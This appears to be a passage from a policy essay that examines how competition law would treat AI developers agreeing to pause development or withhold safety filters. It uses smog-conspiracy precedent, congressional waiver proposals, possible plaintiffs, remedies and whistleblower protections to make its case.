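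An earlier case of the problem is OpenAI's promise, in its charter, to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that comes close to building highly capable general AI before OpenAI does. Felstead thinks the promise might become an agreement to restrict output if OpenAI worked out terms with a competitor. For now, the promise's conditions are too vague to tell when that would happen.

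A company might avoid a pause even if it expected to win in court. Felstead cites the risk of years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits by state attorneys general, who do not have to follow federal policy. But he opposes a general exemption for AI developers and wants a narrow mechanism with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion.

### The objections to a waiver

FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson was suspicious of companies seeking both regulation and an exemption. Giving a personal opinion on 15 September, he said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," according to Mondaq. His concern is that established developers could afford costly new rules that would keep newcomers out, and then use the exemption to avoid competing with one another.

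Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, raised a similar objection, warning that the rules must not come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" (quoted in the Indian Express). Cohere competes with the larger developers, so it has an interest in opposing their plan, but it would also be among the first to suffer if they used a safety standard to exclude rivals. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse".

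Others consider a waiver unnecessary. Mondaq reports that Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, thought existing laws could deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that genuine collaboration on safety and security was already lawful. OpenAI's Chris Lehane also thought his company could discuss safety with Anthropic and Google without a waiver.

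Their argument is convincing for joint tests and warnings about attacks, but less so for an agreement to stop training stronger models. Neither Kanter nor Lehane clearly addressed whether the law would allow such an agreement. Companies could run joint tests and share warnings without an exemption, but a binding pause would still carry the risks that Felstead describes. Officials also cannot stop private claimants from suing, as the *Buist* plaintiffs did three days after Ferguson's remarks.

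Stanley Woodward, the senior Justice Department official in charge of antitrust, offered to discuss the developers' concerns. But on 17 September he said none of them had asked for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. His department was considering updating its cybersecurity guidance for AI. Some developers may have contacted the government soon afterwards, given the approaches Koenig reported in October. Still, Woodward's remark weakens any claim that they had exhausted the existing procedures before Amodei wrote his essay.

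The EU's competition chief argued that competition can reduce the risks of AI and expressed concern about the need to regulate developers (Perlman (2026), in *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). In the same week, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said the EU would invite developers to discuss how public authorities could help them control the pace of development (Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*). The two positions are compatible if public authorities set any limits and developers continue to compete within them.

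Senator Josh Hawley opposed the exemption at a hearing on 30 September and proposed instead to make companies pay for damage caused by AI agents they had designed recklessly, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. His plan would give A a reason to add safeguards even if B and C did not. But it could also give the developers the same liability motive for joint withholding that SawStop attributed to the saw makers, so Congress would still need antitrust law to deal with an agreement between developers.

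In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of antitrust experts whether agreements to slow or coordinate AI releases should receive special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in agency guidance. One preferred regulation before release, and another suggested a standards body. At least one was open to an exemption for explicit coordination. The Chamber did not publish names or a count, so the poll is better evidence of the arguments than of how common each view is.

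### The proposals in Congress

Members of Congress had begun drafting exemptions before Amodei's essay. Representative Bob Latta's June 2026 proposal, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, would have protected competitors that exchanged information about AI security risks in good faith and only for a security purpose. It would also have protected exchanges whose sole purpose was to coordinate strategies for reducing those risks through delay.

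A, B and C might invoke the provision on delay by claiming that they were postponing their filters to keep the design from attackers. The words "exclusive purpose" should defeat that claim if their main aim was to save money, but someone would need access to their internal messages to establish their aim.

In July, Latta and three other members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill with more explicit limits. According to the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), companies could share information and assistance to deal with risks such as foreign theft, distillation and weaponisation of American models. They would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action and would bear the burden of proof. Boycotts, price fixing and market allocation would remain illegal, as would cooperation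 outside the listed risks.

These limits would make it hard to exempt an ordinary agreement to leave out filters. A, B and C would have to explain to the department how leaving out a weapons filter protected their models from foreign misuse. A joint refusal to license the filter to D could still be a boycott.

In a statement published by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), a Google official welcomed the bill as a way to share threat intelligence and collaborate on standards and benchmarks. Developers can treat benchmarks as a ceiling as well as a minimum, so the final law should leave them each free to exceed the benchmarks and advertise that they do.

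Earlier in 2026, senators secured a narrow AI exemption in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Defense Daily's *Industry Groups ‘Urge’ Congress To Block Stock Buyback Restriction* reported that lawmakers were still negotiating the bill in November. No AI exemption was known to have become law by December.

### Whether the proposals would shelter joint withholding

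Hua and Belfield's approach creates the least risk because it works within existing European law and would not legalize any unlawful agreement. A, B and C could still hide a promise to delay their filters inside a project that followed this approach, but the promise would be as open to challenge as before.

Felstead suggests going further by amending the joint research statute to allow limits on output that have a demonstrable link to reducing risk, under a transparent, temporary and reviewable process. A plain agreement to abandon working filters could not meet that test, but an agreement to postpone them might if A, B and C claimed that an unreliable filter would give hospitals false confidence. Reviewers would need the developers' test results to know whether the claim was honest. Congress could reduce the problem by allowing limits only on training or releasing more powerful models, not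 on safeguards.

His other legislative proposal, an exemption for sharing information about AI risks, would be safer if it covered only the sharing itself. A could then tell B about a failed test, but the exemption would not cover their decision about what to do next.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute wants the agencies to include a safe harbour for AI safety and security work in their new guidelines. Companies would then know when the agencies are unlikely to sue, but private parties could still sue them. The safe harbour would not cover naked agreements on price or output, restraints unrelated to the project, unjustified rules that exclude outsiders, or unnecessary exchanges of sensitive information. The institute borrows these exclusions from Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel.

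The list has a gap that companies could exploit to withhold safety techniques jointly. A, B and C could again argue that leaving out a filter does not restrict output, and they could describe a common launch date as part of the project. The agencies could close the gap by expanding the list to include agreements that reduce quality or delay a member's own safety technique.

Amodei's proposal is harder to assess because the published request does not define which conversations the waiver would cover. Developers who discuss what standard a dangerous model must meet before release will also discuss which safeguards are good enough. The safeguards they agree on could become the most that any of them offers. Four conditions would make this less likely, but each has a weakness.

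| Condition | How it would help | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of the agreement and test results | Customers and officials could ask why the members were not using a filter that worked | The members could publish a harmless agreement and settle launch dates privately |
| Open membership on fair security terms | D could obtain the filter and the warnings | If every developer joined an agreement to withhold, buyers would have no alternative |
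| Freedom to exceed the common level | B could switch on its filter early or offer a better one | B might still wait if A had privately revealed that it would not compete |
| Government presence | An official could demand evidence for a delay and refuse to approve it | The official might lack the expertise to recognise a false excuse, or might favour established companies |

Freedom to exceed the common level is the most important condition, because an agreement to withhold cannot bind a member that keeps this freedom. The other conditions help show whether members really have it. Publication would be particularly useful if it included members' reasons for delaying a technique, since outside researchers could then check those reasons.

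Government presence alone is weaker protection. Officials worked on smog for years while the carmakers told them that exhaust controls were not ready. An official who supervises A, B and C should therefore be able to see each developer's test results separately. Each developer should also be free to contradict the others, as the carmakers were under the 1982 smog decree.

A pause works only if nobody goes faster, but its participants can still be free to exceed the common level of safeguards. A, B and C could agree not to train a stronger model for six months while each remained free to improve its filter, publish its tests and sell better protection.

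Some cases would not fit this division. If B needed a stronger model to monitor its existing agents, a limit on capabilities would also delay a safety technique. The agreement could let B train the model for monitoring only and have an independent evaluator check that B did not sell it for other uses.

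## Who could sue, and what a court could order

No exemption from competition law for AI is known to have become law, so governments, customers and rivals could all challenge an agreement by A, B and C to leave out their weapons filters. The possible victims of an attack, who are most endangered by the missing filters, would probably have the weakest claim under American antitrust law. In the 1970s, courts rejected similar claims from people harmed by smog.

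### Government enforcers

The Justice Department can bring a civil case under Section 1 and ask a judge to end the agreement. It must prove the agreement and, unless the per se rule applies, harm to competition, but it need not show that it lost anything itself. In a criminal case it would have to prove the offence beyond reasonable doubt. The department chose to bring a civil case about smog, and a criminal case about filters seems unlikely too. The federal government can also sue for triple damages as a customer if the agreement cost it money.

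The FTC can use Section 5 of the FTC Act against the agreement or an invitation that nobody accepted. It can order the developers to stop, but it cannot normally fine them for a first breach of the competition rules. Section 5 also forbids deceiving consumers. If A told hospitals that its filter was running when it was not, the FTC could act on the false claim without proving that B or C knew about it.

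State attorneys general can enforce both federal antitrust law and their own states' laws. Since 1976 they have also been able to seek triple damages for residents who lost money. This covers individual subscribers, but a hospital or bank has to bring its own claim.

The European Commission and the UK's CMA can investigate, decide the case and fine the developers without first going to court, though the developers can appeal. Each authority must prove an agreement or concerted practice and, unless it restricts competition by object, its effects on competition. The CMA applies a British law modelled on Article 101 to agreements that may affect trade within the UK.

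A government victory at trial can help private claimants. Law360's *Yelp Gets To Lock In Part Of DOJ's Search Win Over Google* reports that Yelp, a business-review site, persuaded a California judge to bar Google from again denying that it had monopolised general search. Yelp therefore did not have to prove a large part of its case. A settlement like the 1969 smog decree would not help a customer of A, B or C in this way.

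### Antitrust injury

A private claimant seeking damages must show injury to its "business or property". It must also show antitrust injury, a requirement from *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977). Brunswick, a large maker of bowling equipment, had bought bowling centres that could not pay their debts. Pueblo, which owned competing centres, said the purchases were illegal and claimed the profits it would have earned if the centres had closed.

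The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this claim because Pueblo had lost money from its competitors staying open, and antitrust law exists to protect competition. The Court held that a claimant's injury must be of the type antitrust law was meant to prevent, and must result from whatever makes the defendant's conduct unlawful.

A hospital could meet this test if it pays for a less safe model because A, B and C have stopped competing on safety. A person injured in an attack planned with B's model has suffered far more, but might not meet the test because they may never have bought or sold anything in the affected market.

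### The suits that followed the smog case

The smog plaintiffs faced this problem before the U.S. Supreme Court named it in *Brunswick*. In August 1970, fifteen states asked the Court to hear their case against the carmakers directly. The State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970) describes damage to health, crops, forests and buildings. The states said nobody could measure this damage in money, so they asked instead for an order requiring the carmakers to carry out an accelerated research programme and produce a fully effective control, or a pollution-free engine, as early as feasible. If the evidence allowed, the deadline would be the date by which the device would have existed without the conspiracy.

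A judge setting that deadline would have had to decide what the carmakers would have invented and when. The states also claimed the cars were a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights everyone shares. In 1972 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case itself and left the states to sue in the lower federal courts.

Cities, states and farmers were already suing the carmakers, but in 1973 the Ninth Circuit rejected their claims for damages. The farmers had lost crops to smog, and crops are business property, but the court also required a claimant to belong to the part of the economy where competition had broken down. The farmers neither competed with the carmakers nor sold them pollution controls.

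The Ninth Circuit left open whether the plaintiffs could obtain an order, so they asked Judge Manuel Real in Los Angeles to make the carmakers pay to fit pollution controls to cars already on the road. Real (1973), in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, assumed that the carmakers had agreed to delay installing devices they already had or could readily make. He accepted that a court could order a company to repair continuing damage from a past violation. But he held that such an order must restore or maintain competition, and the plaintiffs had said that the carmakers were now "competing like crazy".

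He also refused to order air-quality testing, computerised traffic control or better public transport. He thought the plaintiffs were trying to "squeeze a nuisance body into an antitrust form". He dismissed 34 suits. ELR's *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976) records that the Ninth Circuit ruled against the remaining plaintiffs, including 22 states, in June 1976.

Judge Real was probably right about the remedy, because fitting devices to old cars would have cleaned the air without giving anyone a better choice of new ones. His statement that the alleged conspiracy had nothing to do with the marketplace was less convincing, since carmakers can compete on how clean their cars are. He also wrote that antitrust law exists to assure consumers of the best product at the lowest price. Someone who wanted a cleaner car in 1962 might have sued on that principle, but these plaintiffs based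 their case on dirty air.

Victims of an AI-assisted attack might not get as far as the plaintiffs before Judge Real did. In *Cargill v. Monfort* (1986), the Supreme Court held that even a private claimant who seeks only a court order must show a threatened antitrust injury.

EU law is more open to claims from people outside the market. *Otis v Land Oberösterreich* (2019) concerned a cartel of lift makers. An Austrian region that subsidised housing loans said the cartel had raised building costs, causing the region to lend more than it otherwise would have. The Court of Justice held that the region could seek compensation if it proved that the cartel had caused its loss, even though it was neither a customer nor a supplier in the lift market.

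A victim would still find it hard to prove that the agreement caused the harm. Suppose there is a 70% chance that B would have used its filter without the agreement, a 95% chance that the filter would have caught the attacker's request, and a 50% chance that the attacker would then have given up. The chance that the agreement caused the harm is about 33% (0.70 × 0.95 × 0.50), which is too low if the court requires causation to be more likely than not.

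### Customers and the product that never existed

Customers are better placed to sue, though not all of them can claim damages. *Illinois Brick Co. v. Illinois* (1977) generally limits federal antitrust damages to direct buyers. A hospital that gets B's model through a software company would usually have to seek damages under state law, and only some states allow the claim.

A direct buyer must then show what it would have received if A, B and C had competed. Two groups of consumers tried to do this in lawsuits against Google before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. They said Google's deals to be the default search engine on phones and browsers had held back rivals that would have offered more privacy and fewer advertisements. MediaPost's *Google Must Face Search Users' Antitrust Claims, Judge Rules* quotes Judge Lin as finding it plausible that viable alternatives would have emerged in a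 more competitive market.

She explained this reasoning more fully in the second case, in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The consumers could point to small search engines that already offered what they wanted. DuckDuckGo protected users' privacy, and Microsoft's Bing rewarded users with up to about 25 cents a day. Google argued that it had chosen not to add certain privacy protections because it wanted to give users a better experience. Judge Lin replied that Google might have chosen differently under more competitive pressure.

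By the same reasoning, A could not have a customer's claim dismissed just because A had never used a filter. But the customer would later need evidence. *Consumers Call Google Search Damages 'Palpably Obvious'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the first group of consumers argued it was "impossible" for them not to have been harmed. A week later Google said the consumers had offered no evidence, from witnesses or experts, that a more private or ad-free search engine would have emerged, according to *Google pushes for summary judgment in US antitrust case over search deal* (MLex, 2026).

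In September Judge Lin ruled for Google. The consumers had not provided evidence that better options could have been available without the deals (Eslinger, *Google Shakes Suit Over Search Engine Default Agreements*, 2026). A year earlier, another judge on the same court had ruled against Facebook users because there was "too great an analytical gap" between their expert's facts and conclusions (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Wins Summary Judgment in Facebook User Antitrust Lawsuit*, 2025).

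These rulings matter most for a technique that the developers never finished. If A, B and C abandoned their filters after a month of research, a customer would have to prove that the filters would have worked, that at least one developer would have sold its filter, and that the customer would have benefited. This would be much easier to prove for a finished filter, because the customer could use A's test results, a planned launch date or the experience of hospitals that took part in a trial.

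American courts require stronger proof that a plaintiff suffered a loss than of how large the loss was. In *Bigelow v. RKO* (1946), the Supreme Court held that a wrongdoer should bear the risk of the uncertainty its own wrong created. A hospital that showed it would probably have had a filter without the collusion could therefore estimate what the filter was worth to it.

On 30 November 2026, 22 consumers filed a new case against Google, claiming that it paid Apple billions of dollars to stay out of the search business (Eslinger, 2026, *Google-Apple Deal Hurt Consumers, Antitrust Redo Suit Says*). This case is closer to joint withholding because the consumers allege that a potential competitor agreed not to develop a product. To get damages, they will still have to show what Apple would have built and how it would have helped them.

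### Excluded suppliers and rivals

E, the outside filter maker, could measure its loss more easily than a hospital could. If A had been about to license E's filter before the three developers agreed to refuse it, the draft licence would show what A was willing to pay. Ryobi's signed offer of a 3% royalty could have been similar evidence for SawStop. E would have to prove that the developers jointly refused its filter, that the refusal harmed competition, and that E lost sales because of the refusal rather than because the filter was slow or expensive.

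A supplier does not automatically have a right to sue. In their cases against Google, Chegg and Penske Media argued that they supplied data for its search index and that their losses were "inextricably intertwined" with those of Google's new AI competitors. Search Engine Journal reports that Judge Mehta accepted neither argument and held that the publishers lacked standing to challenge Google's alleged search monopoly.

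E has a stronger position because it wants to sell filters and the agreement is meant to keep its filter out. D, the smaller developer, could claim lost sales if A, B and C refused it a filter that its customers demanded. In most federal cases, both would have to sue within four years, a deadline SawStop missed.

### How a secret agreement comes to light

Competition authorities often learn of cartels from a member that confesses. In the EU, the first company to report a secret cartel can escape the fine entirely, as Daimler did in the diesel case. If A feared that B was about to confess, A would have a strong reason to confess first.

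The American version would probably attract A less. The first company to report can avoid criminal charges for itself and for employees who cooperate. A federal law also lets it pay claimants only their actual loss, instead of three times that amount, if it helps them with their case. But the programme covers only criminal antitrust violations. If the Justice Department treated an agreement about filters as a civil matter, A would gain little by confessing and would give its customers evidence against it.

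Evidence could also come from the participants' own records. The Justice Department can demand documents before it sues, and the European Commission can search offices without warning. Private claimants usually have to survive a motion to dismiss before they can obtain documents. AI developers' records may be unusually helpful because software teams keep a dated history of changes. That history could show that A's filter passed its tests in March and that someone switched it off the day after a call with B.

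Employees may know why a company withheld a safety technique, but the laws that protect them if they report it have gaps. The Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act of 2020 forbids American employers to punish workers who report criminal antitrust violations to the federal government or to a supervisor. A worker fired for reporting can seek reinstatement and back pay. The Act does not cover violations that are only civil, and an engineer who finds a suspicious email may not know whether it points to a criminal violation or a civil one.

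California's frontier AI law protects some of the same people for reporting a different problem, a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. It covers employees whose work involves assessing or managing serious safety risks, and large developers must offer them an anonymous way to report internally. An engineer who knows that B has shelved a working weapons filter might qualify, but a salesperson who overhears the three developers settling a launch date probably would not. The EU's whistleblower directive has fewer gaps because it applies to breaches of both competition law and the AI Act.

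Rewards might encourage more people to come forward. The CMA offers up to £250,000 for information about cartels. In July 2025 the Justice Department and the U.S. Postal Service announced rewards of 15% to 30% of the criminal fine in some antitrust cases. The US programme requires a fine of at least $1 million and an effect on the Postal Service, so it would rarely pay someone who reported an agreement about AI filters.

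### The FTC's inquiry into AI developers

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). A senior FTC official said the agency was looking into allegations of unfair or deceptive acts (ABC News, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation also covers METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

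In October, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, an unnamed source said the agency wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing and privacy materials. The agency also reportedly planned to question top executives.

None of these reports says the FTC suspects collusion. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, distinguishes the inquiry from a 2024 FTC competition study of partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies. She notes that the agency has not said whether it has found any violation. Documents about safeguards could reveal why a company left one out, but a company can have many reasons to do so without any agreement with competitors.

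### Comparing the remedies

The earlier example can be used to compare what the remedies might achieve. Each developer has annual sales of $30 billion and saves $1 billion a year by leaving out the filter.

| Remedy | What it could do | What it could leave unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Take away some or all of the saving | The filters could stay off, and the money would go to the government |
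| Triple damages | Compensate customers or excluded companies and make the agreement costly | Victims outside the market would probably get nothing |
| Ban on the agreement | Let each developer use its filter before the others | Each could still decide against it |
| Compulsory licence | Give D a filter that it could not obtain otherwise | A, B and C would not have to use it |
| Ordered publication | Let buyers compare test results and let regulators see what is possible | Buyers might not care, and some details could help attackers |

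The usual maximum US fine of $100 million would take back about five weeks of one developer's saving. Prosecutors could ask for a fine of up to twice the gain or loss from the offence, but only in a criminal case and if they proved the amount. The maximum EU fine of 10% of worldwide turnover would be at least $3 billion for each developer, or three years' savings.

Triple damages depend on how much the filter was worth to customers. If its absence cost them 1% of the $90 billion they spend each year, their annual loss would be $900 million and the award would be $2.7 billion, almost as much as the $3 billion the three developers save together. If the loss were 0.1%, the developers would pay $270 million and keep most of the saving. The $10 billion of damage to outsiders in the earlier example would not count toward the award.

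A ban should cover ways the developers could rebuild the agreement, such as discussing launch dates or joint prices for outsiders' filters. The 1969 smog decree did this for exhaust controls and also required the carmakers to license their old shared patents without royalties.

The Google search case shows how a modern court can order companies to share. In September 2025 Judge Mehta prohibited exclusive distribution deals and required Google to share some search data (Kahn and Oreskovic, 2025, *Judge rules Google must share some search data*). *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* (Sharma, 2026) explains that Google must also license its search results to qualified competitors. In the first year a competitor can use them for no more than 40% of queries, so it still has to build its own search engine.

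A court could similarly let D use A's filter for a few years while D developed its own. But Judge Mehta was dealing with an illegal monopoly, and a court might think that three developers who had merely agreed to withhold their filters should only have to end the agreement. The EU's General Court took a similar view in *Automec* (1992), holding that the Commission could not use what is now Article 101 to make a carmaker supply a particular dealer, because there were other ways to end the infringement.

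Sharma doubts that the limits on Google's contracts will change much, because Google can still pay to be the default and rivals cannot outbid it. A ban on the filter agreement would also change little if the developers still had no commercial reason to use their filters.

A court could create such a reason by ordering the companies to publish information that lets customers see which model is safer. Judge Kessler ordered the cigarette companies to publish corrective statements about smoking, though under RICO rather than antitrust law. A judge could order A, B and C to publish how many dangerous requests their filters caught, while keeping the technical details confidential.

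### Getting developers to use the filter

Whether A would switch on its filter after a ban depends on how many customers the filter would win. In the earlier example, all three developers could obey the court and still leave their filters off if switching one on would win a developer less than about 2.8 percentage points of the market.

Liability law could change that calculation. An American victim could sue B for negligence, citing the case about the tugs without radios. In the EU, new product liability rules apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. They expressly cover software, including AI, and let an injured person claim compensation for a defective product without proving negligence. In either place, the victim would still have to show that the missing filter caused the injury, and the developer would blame the criminal who misused its model.

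States could also sue for public nuisance, which Judge Real thought was the smog plaintiffs' real claim, or under consumer protection law. Engadget reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on consumer protection grounds in October 2026. In such a case, a court could issue an order about safeguards if the company had misled its customers about them.

But liability mostly works after someone has been hurt, and a weapons attack could cause more damage than a developer could pay for. A regulator can act earlier. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk or restrict the sale of a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could therefore require better protection even if A, B and C had each independently left out their filters.

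American courts are unlikely to use antitrust law to require a weapons filter on every frontier model. According to The Business Times, Judge Mehta wrote in the Chegg and Penske cases that antitrust law was no substitute for legislators' power to address the economic harm that innovation may cause. If Congress wants such a requirement, it will probably have to pass a law.
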